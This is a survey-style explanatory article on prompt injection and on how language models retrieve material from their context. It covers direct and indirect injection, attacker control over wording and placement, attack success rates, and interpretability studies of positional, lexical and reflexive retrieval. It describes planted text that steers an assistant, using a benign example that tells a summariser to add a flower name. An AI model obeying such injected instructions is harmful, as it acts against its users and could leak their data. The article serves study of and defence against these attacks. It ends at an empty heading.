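# Prompt injection and the competition between positional and content-based retrieval in language models

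## What prompt injection is and what the attacker controls

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker gets their own text into the material the model reads, and the model follows it as if the developer or the user had written it. Email assistants, coding tools, search chatbots and browser agents are all at risk because they feed the model text written by strangers. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of the field, lists working exploits against commercial products, including one that extracted private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. It also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and reports that most people in the field now think developers can contain the problem but cannot solve it.

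Suppose a user gives an assistant the address of an article about growing tomatoes and asks for a summary. A sentence near the bottom of the page asks any AI model that reads it to end the summary with the name of a flower. The assistant should summarise the article and leave out the flower, because that request did not come from the user. Adding the flower would be harmless, but the same failure would be a serious breach if the sentence had asked the assistant to forward the user's email.

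### How the text reaches the model

The assistant's context, meaning all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, comes from several sources. The developer has written standing instructions about how to summarise, the user has typed a request, and a tool has fetched the page. The application joins these into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that the software keeps a list of messages, each with a role (such as system, user or assistant) and content. A template turns the list into a single sequence and inserts control tokens that show where messages begin or end. Many templates finish with tokens that open the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

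People call these control tokens role tags. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural meaning and no linguistic one. Formats differ even between models derived from the same base model. Hugging Face compares two such chat models, one of which marks only the start and end of the user's messages, while the other labels each speaker. In either format, the sentence about the flower consists of ordinary tokens, just like the user's request, and only the tags around it show that it came from a web page.

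The tags are supposed to show how much authority each stretch of text has. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a user tag marks outside text that needs a response, a tool tag marks outside content that the model should consider but never obey, and a tag for the model's own reasoning marks text to trust and act on. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and adjustable defaults. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher level delegates it to them. Among instructions of equal rank, a later message supersedes an earlier one, so the intended design already depends partly on position.

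Delegation complicates the rule. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally wants it to respect the project's README file, even though that file arrives as tool output. OpenAI therefore asks models to judge each source, giving more trust to an instruction file in the working directory than to a stray text file in a downloads folder, and none to a random web page. In one of its worked examples, which is close to the tomato case, a page contains an instruction for visiting models to put a link in their answer, and the correct answer omits the link.

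All of this describes a goal, and OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. The presence of tags also does not guarantee that a model relies on them. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a two-layer network could read the role from the control tokens, but that training may instead teach a model to rely on other cues, which work in ordinary conversations and fail under attack.

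### Direct and indirect injection

Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is outside data (documents, web pages, tool outputs, stored memories). In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and puts the hostile text into u. In an indirect injection, a third party plants it in d, and the user, who may never see it, is the victim. The flower sentence is an indirect injection. Both kinds override someone's legitimate instructions, whereas a jailbreak targets the model's safety training. The injected request can be harmless in itself.

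In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can edit something the agent will read but cannot change the user's request, the system prompt or the model's parameters. (An agent is a model that works in steps and calls tools such as a browser or a file reader.) The attacker therefore controls only the text and its placement. They write an injection as a pair (c, ℓ), where c is the content and ℓ = (s, p) is the placement. Here s is a surface, such as a README file, an email or a web page, and p is a position within that surface. On the tomato site, the surface might be the article or the comments below it, and the position might be the start, the middle or the end. The content c includes the wording, meaning how the text phrases and formats a fixed goal.

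The attacker does not control what the user wants, which affects both whether a piece of text counts as an injection and how likely the attack is to succeed. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document with a line telling the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. The line is part of the content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. It is therefore impossible to tell from the sentence alone whether it is an injection. Someone who edits one page also does not control how many other documents the application loads with it, or in what order.

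### Attention and the residual stream

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, the neural network behind nearly all current language models. At each layer, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it scores each token up to and including *i* by taking the dot product of that token's key with *i*'s query. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, then sums the values in proportion to their weights. Token *i* therefore receives $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$, where $a_{ij}$ is proportional to $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$ and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Each layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Most models also encode a token's position in its query and key, so the score depends on both position and content.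 Because the weights add up to one, any weight a head puts on the flower sentence is unavailable for the user's request. However, a large weight does not prove influence, because the corresponding value may be small or later layers may cancel its effect.

The residual stream is the vector that the model keeps for each token as it passes through the layers. It begins as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer reads it, computes an update through attention and a further network that handles each token separately, and adds the update back in. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for what comes next. By the middle layers, a token's vector holds much information that attention has fetched from earlier text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property off the vector, such as the role the model seems to assign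 to the token. They can also alter the vector mid-run and watch the output change, which is better evidence of cause. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports such an experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers took the contrast between resisting and complying from runs with direct injections and transferred it, at layer 24, into 44 runs in which the model had complied with an indirect injection. The model then refused in 95.5% of them. A vector averaged from indirect-injection runs produced refusals in only 15.9% at the same layer, so the result depends heavily on which vector is transferred.

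### Two kinds of retrieval

The word "retrieval" covers two processes that are easy to confuse. External retrieval is the search step, outside the model, that selects which documents enter the context. Internal retrieval is the model's own selection of which part of the context to use next. If the user provides the address of the tomato article, external retrieval is not needed. If the user asks for a summary of the best advice on tomatoes, a search engine has to select the page before the flower sentence can affect the model.

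An attacker can't assume that planted text will be selected. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested planted text on 11 standard search collections and found that, without optimisation for search, it never came up in response to natural queries. The paper also shows that a determined attacker can get the text retrieved. Many experiments skip this step by putting the planted text straight into the context. They can be informative about internal retrieval, but they don't show how often an attack would get that far.

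A model may not follow an attacker's instruction even when the text containing it reaches the context. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures retrieval and compliance separately. The study gave two small models 104 planted pages, chosen because a search had ranked them among its top five results. It confirmed no case in which a model carried out the planted instruction, but left four cases unresolved in each test condition. Part of the explanation may be that the models were not capable of carrying out the instruction. Five answers that first looked like successes lacked the letter-shifting cipher that the instruction required.

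### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an injection is its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the injected text asks. It is a product of two quantities:

$$\text{attack success rate} = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{read})$$

The first factor is delivery, the share of trials in which the model reads the injected text. The second is compliance, the share of those trials in which the model follows it. The equation is exact because a model cannot follow text it never read.

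Suppose that 1,000 users ask for a summary of the tomato article. If the flower sentence is in the body of the article, the assistant reads it in 900 runs. If it is in the comments, which load on a separate page, the assistant reads it in 200. In both cases, the assistant complies in 30% of the runs in which it reads the sentence. The sentence therefore succeeds 270 times in the body and 60 times in the comments, for success rates of 27% and 6%. These rates differ only because the assistant reads the comments less often, but a researcher who saw only the rates might conclude that the model complies more readily with text in articles than in comments.

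Guo and colleagues found that an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro opened README and to-do files in under 5% of its coding runs, but code and data files in 77 to 88%. They therefore mostly report the success rate among runs in which the agent read the injected text. That rate is the right one for studying the model, but a system's operator also needs the success rate across all runs. When the agent seldom opens a file, the conditional rate rests on few runs, and those runs may be unusual in other ways.

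"Obeyed" also needs a definition, because scoring methods can nearly agree on full successes but differ widely on partial ones. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applies two scoring methods to the same 14,560 runs of an agent system. Under the first, 5.6% of runs were full successes and 2.0% were partial; under the second, 5.3% were full and 7.3% were partial. In another 21.6% of runs, by the first method, planted content reached the model but neither a full nor a partial attack followed. An agent may also try to obey and fail, as GPT-4o did in 18% of the failed attacks where it had read the injection in Guo and colleagues' tool-use tests.

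### The argument in five premises

The suspicion that an attacker can profit from the way models use their context breaks down into five premises.

1. A model finds what it uses through several mechanisms, some based on position and some on content, and these compete.
2. Text that should not matter to the task can win the competition.
3. An injected instruction competes in the way that a misleading fact does.
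4. Placement and wording change what wins.
5. An attacker can control both and can predict their effect.

The competing mechanisms locate an item by its place in an ordered list (positional), by the queried word it was paired with (lexical), or by a pointer to the item itself (reflexive). Researchers study them with factual questions, where one answer has to displace another, as when a wrong date replaces the right one. The argument looks weakest when it moves from facts to instructions, because an assistant can write a faithful summary and still add the flower. Obeying an instruction also involves treating the text as entitled to direct the work, which reporting a fact does not.

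Placement could matter even if the first three premises were false. Guo and colleagues attribute their results to agents trusting some regions of their environment more than others, an explanation that doesn't require competition between positional and content-based mechanisms. Evidence that moving an injection from one file to another raises its success rate therefore supports the fourth premise but does not establish the mechanism.

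Moving a piece of text also changes several things at once. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out that a source fixes the text's position, its role tag and the label that names it, all together. They separated these factors by giving 14 open-weight models harmless conflicting instructions, such as rival rules for capitalising a name. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the earlier one won in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, the earlier one won in only 23 to 63%. Order therefore affects which instruction a model follows, at least when none is hostile. But the better position can change depending on whether a message boundary separates the instructions. The application's developer chooses that boundary, and an outsider may not be able to see it, so predicting the better position is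 harder for an attacker than controlling where the text goes.

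## How a model finds a fact in its context

A language model finds facts in its context through several mechanisms, which compete with each other. Researchers test this with invented facts, which a model cannot know from its training. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model should answer "Ann". This requires tracking which name goes with which food. Researchers call this entity binding, and each set of linked items, such as Ann and pie, an entity group.

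The model could find Ann in two obvious ways. It could look for the word "pie" and take the name that goes with it, or work out that the question concerns the second group and take the name from there. Both methods give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. To find out, researchers have to change the model's internal state while it runs.

### The earlier view: order in the list

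Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B pairs of facts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors of both items in a pair, and answers a question by finding the attribute whose tag matches the name. To test this, they estimated the difference between the two pairs' tags and used it to swap the tags on the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping the tags on both the names and the countries cancelled the effect, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same size barely changed accuracy.

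The tag does not depend on where a token stands in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt also altered the model's position encoding so that the two names moved past each other, the answers hardly changed. In this literature, "position" therefore usually means an item's order in a list (first, second, third). *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes a small subspace of the model's internal state that mainly encodes order and determines which items the model binds together. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) likewise concludes that models track entities by the position of the correct one, both before and after further training on tasks such as mathematics.

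*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model could use such a marker. While reading, the model stores a copy of the order marker (the address) next to information it may need later (the payload). When a question arrives, it places a second copy (the pointer) at the final token. The model computes the final token's query from the pointer and the earlier token's key from the address. Because the pointer and address match, the attention score is high, and attention copies the payload to the final token.

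Their evidence comes from pairs of stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on an original story and on a second one, then copied the final token's vector from the second run into the first. In their example, the correct answer was coffee in the original story and tea in the second, but after the copy the model answered beer, the first drink in the original story. The copied vector had apparently carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading. Copies made between layers 34 and 52 had this effect. After layer 56, the copy produced the second story's answer in all 80 cases, because by then the vector held the answer itself.

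Most of this evidence comes from lists of two or three facts, where nearly every item is either first or last. The studies that used lists of seven facts still found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour less well.

### Three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 groups and found that order alone did not explain the answers. They distinguish three mechanisms by what the model holds at the final token just before it looks up the answer. In the positional mechanism, it holds the relevant group's place in the list. In the lexical mechanism, it holds the word in the question and uses it to find the paired item. In the reflexive mechanism, it holds a pointer that leads directly to the answer's token.

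The reflexive mechanism handles questions that the lexical mechanism cannot, because attention only runs backwards. Take the sentence "Ann loves pie". When the model computes its vector for "pie", it has already read "Ann", so it can store a trace of "Ann" there. It can then answer "What does Ann love?" by searching for a token with that trace, which is the lexical mechanism. But the vector for "Ann" cannot contain a trace of "pie", which comes later, so the same kind of search cannot answer "Who loves pie?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that "Ann" produces a pointer to itself, which the model copies to "pie" as it reads on. When "pie" appears again in the question, the model fetches the pointer from the earlier "pie", passes it to the final token and follows it back to "Ann".

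They checked this route by blocking attention in gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, on a task about which box holds which object. When the answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% after they stopped the question word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token just after it. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% after they stopped the question word from attending to any entity in the list. The lexical mechanism can apparently work from the question word alone, while the reflexive one needs an extra lookup.

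### Making each mechanism predict a different answer

The main experiment uses an interchange intervention. The researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an internal vector from one run into the other at the same layer, and let the second run continue. Everything depends on the choice of inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate it with this pair:

| | Original input | Paired input |
|---|---|---|
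| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copy the final token's vector from the paired run into the original run. If the vector encodes the position of the relevant group, the model will retrieve "jam" from the second group of the original list. If it encodes the word "Ann", the model will answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original list. If it encodes a pointer to "pie", the model will answer "pie". If the copy has no effect, the model will still answer "tea".

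This only works if the researchers copy the vector before the model has retrieved the answer, so they used the last layer before retrieval, which they located separately for each model. An output of "pie" is still ambiguous, because "pie" is also the correct answer to the paired question and the vector might already contain it. In a further test, they changed the paired list so that the answer was "cod", a word that did not appear in the original list. The model did not output "cod" when they copied the vector at the chosen layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. At the chosen layer, the vector therefore contained a pointer that had no target in the original list, rather than the answer itself.

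The study covers nine models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It uses ten tasks, one of which is about who performed which music on which instrument. It tested all nine models on two of the tasks, but only two models on all ten.

The positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the copied vector referred to a group at the start or end of the list. In the middle of a 20-group list, it accounted for only about 20% of gemma-2-2b-it's answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. The reflexive mechanism mattered more than the lexical one when the answer came first in its group, and less when the answer came last.

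Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions. They clustered around the group that the positional mechanism would have chosen, and became rarer with distance from it. Order therefore still influenced retrieval in the middle of the list, but it only led the model to an approximate position. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors gave a similar result. They easily separated the first and last groups from the others, but the middle groups overlapped, increasingly so as the list grew longer.

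### The mixture formula

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's whole probability distribution over the possible answers. For each group *i* in a list of *n*, they calculate a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}} \cdot \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L] \cdot \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R] \cdot \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on $i_P$, so nearby groups also receive some of the positional score. Its spread is a quadratic function of the place in the list, $\sigma(i_P) = \alpha (i_P/n)^2 + \beta (i_P/n) + \gamma$. The other two terms are "one-hot", so they add their weights only to $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. The weights and the coefficients $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to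 data.

This example, with invented weights, shows why the spread matters. Suppose a context lists 20 gardeners and the vegetable each one grows, and the user asks what one of them grows. With a spread of 0.5, the neighbour of the correct item gets $e^{-1/(2 \times 0.5^2)} = e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the positional peak. With a spread of 3, it gets $e^{-1/18}$, or about 95%. The peak also drops from 0.80 to 0.13, because the area under a Gaussian is fixed.

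Suppose the positional weight is 10, the lexical weight is 3, and the reflexive term is left out. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a question about the first gardener, with a spread of 0.5, position alone gives the correct answer a probability of 99%. For a question about the tenth, with a spread of 3, position alone gives the correct answer 10%, barely more than it gives the ninth or the eleventh. Adding the lexical term raises that probability to about 70%.

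The same weights also determine which gardener the model favors when the mechanisms disagree. The lexical mechanism outweighs the positional one only when the positional signal is blurred. If position points to the first gardener and the lexical mechanism to the sixth, the first gets 99% and the sixth less than 1%. If position points to the tenth and the lexical mechanism to the fifteenth, the tenth gets 6% and the fifteenth 44%.

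To fit the real weights, the researchers performed 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ in a 20-group list. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on half of the rest. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon similarity, is one minus the divergence between the predicted distribution *p* and the observed distribution *q*:

$$1 - \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)\right], \quad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

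KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. The result is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share no outcomes. These are the scores for gemma-2-2b-it on the music task, by where the answer stood within its group of three entities:

| Version of the formula | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, Gaussian position | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
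| All three mechanisms, one-hot position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| One-hot position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Lexical only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

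The full formula averages 0.95, while one-hot position, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat as the prevailing view, averages 0.44. One-hot position does worse than giving every group the same probability, because it puts all the probability on one group and gets no credit for being close.

The full formula improves on the older view in two ways: it replaces the one-hot positional term with a Gaussian, and it adds the lexical and reflexive terms. The Gaussian alone raises the average to about 0.76, while adding the two terms and keeping position one-hot raises it to 0.85. So a large part of the gap comes from blurring the positional signal, which is compatible with the view that models retrieve by position alone. But no version without the lexical and reflexive terms comes close to 0.95. Removing the lexical term hurts most when the answer comes last, and removing the reflexive term hurts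 most when it comes first, as expected from the argument about backward attention.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, one-hot position gets 0.53 to 0.56 and the full formula gets 0.92 to 0.94.

### How the mechanisms interact

In ordinary text, the three mechanisms normally point to the same item. For the question "What does Ann love?", order, name and pointer all lead to Ann's group. The researchers had to create disagreement by moving vectors between runs. When they made the positional mechanism agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently gave the shared answer. The competition in premise 1 is therefore real, but the researchers observed it in a state that a model would rarely reach by reading a tidy list.

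When the mechanisms disagree, they can strengthen or weaken one another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed the positional mechanism on group 6 and the reflexive one on group 14, then moved the lexical mechanism along the list. Near group 6, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional signal weaker. Further away, neither affected the other. Near group 14, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one. The mixture formula only adds the three contributions and has no term for these interactions, but its high score suggests that they are small for most combinations.

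The researchers also copied in a vector that referred to a name or food missing from the original list. The model then relied on position alone, and its answers were scattered around the item that the positional mechanism pointed to. Position is therefore partly a fallback for when the content of the question matches nothing in the list.

### Adding filler text

Real documents mix facts with other text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested gemma-2-2b-it on the boxes task with filler added. They wrote 1,000 sentences that contained nothing to bind, such as remarks that a fact was well known, and put up to 500 tokens of them between one group and the next.

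The mix of mechanisms stayed much the same when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and position and the answers scattered around it accounted for slightly more. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the first half of the list had almost no usable positional information, except for the first group, while the second half kept more. The researchers suggest that a weaker lexical signal combined with a noisier positional one might explain why models tend to overlook material in the middle of long contexts.

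In a second test, the researchers separated the effect of the number of facts from the effect of text length by padding shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list. The padded lists behaved much as they had without padding, so the number of competing items mattered more than the number of tokens. Varying the phrasing, with 12 ways of stating each fact, also made little difference.

### What later studies found

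The largest replication, *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026), ran the same tests on 22 open models. It found all three mechanisms in every model family, but the balance between them depended on the model's design. Thirteen of the models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) to encode position in the same way at every layer, and in all thirteen the positional mechanism had the largest share. The other nine are hybrids, which treat position differently in different layers, and some of them leave it out of certain layers. In all nine, including the four Gemma 4 models, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share.

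Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4. Even among the thirteen standard models, position accounted for more than the other two mechanisms combined in only four. Depending on the model, between 6% and 43% of answers matched neither any of the mechanisms nor the original answer, so the three mechanisms leave a good many individual answers unexplained.

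Models differ in many ways besides position encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models from an earlier study, all with the same size and training settings. The first used RoPE in every layer. The second limited half of its layers to a short window of nearby text, which did not reduce its use of position. The third also removed RoPE from the layers that see the whole context, and its ratio of positional to other answers fell from 0.30 to 0.14. A classifier could predict an item's place in the list with 94.8% accuracy from the first model's vectors but only 82.7% from the third's. It could predict which object went with which box with about 99% accuracy from either model's vectors.

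This change made the model less accurate at retrieving one value among several. The researchers hid four keys in a long text, each with its own number, and asked for the number of one. When the keys had no words in common, the RoPE model was right 97.0% of the time and the third model 88.2%. When the keys shared two of their four words, the figures were 84.6% and 57.4%. Yet the third model was far better at returning several values at once, with 80.8% against 35.0% on one such task. A model that relies more on content finds relevant material more easily but also confuses it more easily with material that looks similar. The effect of wording, like that of order, may therefore differ from one model to the next. A model's design can also change without users noticing.

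Training also affects how much a model relies on position versus content. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to retrieve facts about coloured shapes. When trained only on text, it relied almost entirely on position, and its accuracy was 37.2% on lists longer than those it had trained on. After further training with images, where objects have no natural order, it switched mainly to matching content, and its accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%. The researchers found a similar but less complete shift in published models that developers had extended to handle images.

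Other work supports separate signals without repeating the full test. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovers one subspace for order and another for the queried word within the vectors that attention compares. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied the positional signal more closely in lists of four facts. He averaged how a model's state changes when a question switches from one fact to another, such as from the first to the second, then added that change to the model's state in a new context with different names. The intervention succeeded if the model answered with the second fact of the new list. Across all pairs of positions, it succeeded in 84.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% for Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never succeeded.

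Zhou also found that the positional signal follows the order of facts, not names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact, and the models' states encoded her position as second in at least 96% of cases. The internal markers for later facts are closer to each other than the first fact's marker is to its neighbours. If the model picks the marker nearest its current state, a little noise will cause more errors where the markers are close together, which would explain why the positional signal becomes less precise after the start of a list.

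Models also vary widely in how many facts they can keep apart. Ravulapalli and Chadha (*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, 2026) gave open models a list of pairings, then filler text, and asked for one of the pairings. They recorded the list length at which accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy on a single pairing. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, that length ranged from 3 pairings to 24, the most the test allowed. The median was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones. The test measures only the accuracy of the models' answers, so it does not show which mechanism fails as the list grows.

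### From facts to instructions

Premise 1 is well supported for lists of simple facts in open models, but it is less certain how far it extends to the systems that people attack. The nine models in the original study date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Enouen and Galhotra added newer designs, but their models are also small by today's standards. Outside researchers can't run these tests on the leading commercial models because the tests require access to a model's internal state. The results may also not carry over to newer models. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that older models struggle with a task that seems to require several bindings on a single token, while newer frontier models can do it, and suggests that the newer models may have developed more sophisticated ways to bind.

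The facts are also unusually clear-cut. In the lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues built, every name and every food appears once, so each question has exactly one right answer. No list contains a second, false entry for Ann. The test with similar keys comes closer to that kind of conflict, but its keys were still distinct and one answer was correct. None of these experiments includes an attacker or an instruction that the model could obey.

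No published study appears to have applied the three-mechanism test to injected text. In the nearest work, *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used the same basic technique for a different question. They copied internal states between agent runs in which an injection had succeeded and runs in which the agent had resisted it. At layer 20, copying a state from a successful attack raised the attack success rate in the resisted runs to 65.4%, and the reverse copy lowered the rate in the successful runs to 15.2%. Changing the state in a random direction produced a rate of only 5.6% in the resisted runs. Because copying a state carries over everything that differs between the two runs, these results cannot show whether order, a matching word or a pointer led the model to the attacker's text. The more selective tests by Yu and colleagues concern whether the model treats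 text as an instruction or as data. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* also traces compliance through the layers but does not separate the three mechanisms. It reports that an attack is recognisable in the first layer, but that changing the internal state affects compliance only in much later layers.

Replacing the facts with instructions would not be enough to apply the test, because the lexical and reflexive mechanisms both start from a word in the question, such as "Ann" or "pie". A user who asks for a summary of an article about tomatoes has not mentioned a flower, so no word in the request could lead the model to the planted sentence. An attacker might supply a link by repeating words from a likely request, or the model might pick out the sentence because it is phrased as a command, which none of the three mechanisms describes. An experiment would have to set up the user's request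 and the planted one so that order, shared words and grammatical form each predicted a different action.

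## When position and distractors mislead a model

The second premise is that text which should not matter to a task can still change what a model does. Ordinary text without commands is enough to test part of this. If a model answers wrongly because of where the right passage was placed, or because a similar passage was near it, the error must come from how the model selects material from its context.

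### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle*, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023. They gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high at both ends and low in the middle, which showed that the models did not use the whole context equally well. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. Researchers call the advantage of early text a primacy effect and the advantage of late text a recency effect.

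The amount of text seems to have mattered less than the position of the answer. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a small check with the same data. When the answer was in the first document, accuracy barely changed as the total rose from 10 documents to 30. Moving the answer had a larger effect, although the check covered only one model and its position test used 40 questions.

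In large models reading natural text, the end of the curve is usually higher than the beginning, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). A user then sees the model quote the last page perfectly but miss material from the first. The study also reports a case where the beginning was higher.

### How strong the effect is in newer models

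Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document test on eight models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, with 500 questions in each of four languages. For each model, they measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. In English, the gap was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the smallest model. Most models still did slightly better at the two ends, but a two-point gap between the best and worst of five scores may be little more than chance. Some gaps were larger in other languages. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's was 6.2 points, though GPT-5.2's was only 1.2.

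Models that reason at length before answering were even less sensitive to position. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with its reasoning mode on. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In another 28%, it cited documents but missed the most relevant one. Some apparent sensitivity to position may therefore be a failure to compare documents.

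These results may understate the problem, because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset, so most of them probably had little to do with the question. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects when the surrounding text resembled the task. Unlike Liu and colleagues, who moved the answer, they moved the question itself, putting a school maths problem either at the end of a long context or in the middle, with filler on both sides. The filler was ordinary prose, other maths problems with worked solutions, or other maths problems without solutions.

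With prose as filler, position made little difference to most models. Three of the five models in that condition stayed within 4 points of their end-position score at every length, though the small Qwen 2.5-7B lost 30 points at 64,000 tokens. With maths problems as filler, the losses were often severe. These are the percentages of correct answers for four older models and their successors:

| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: middle | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: middle |
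|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 | 90 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 40 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

Three of the four newer models coped well when the surrounding problems were solved, but all four lost at least 20 points when those problems were unsolved. Each figure is based on 50 problems, so the margin of error is up to 14 points either way. That is too wide to rank the models, but it cannot explain why every model did worse in the middle of unsolved problems.

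The wrong answers suggest that the models often solved a surrounding problem instead of the target. Across the five older models, 76% of errors matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems when the target was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the end-position matches to coincidence, since the answers are small whole numbers. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end of the 8,000-token context brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their end-position score. Repeating the problem in the middle was less reliable, raising Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% but leaving Qwen 2.5-7B at 4%.

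Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of position from interference by text that looks like a question. A model that always answered the last problem would score perfectly when the target was at the end and fail when it was in the middle. Some of the models may have found the target but treated another problem as their task.

### Why position matters

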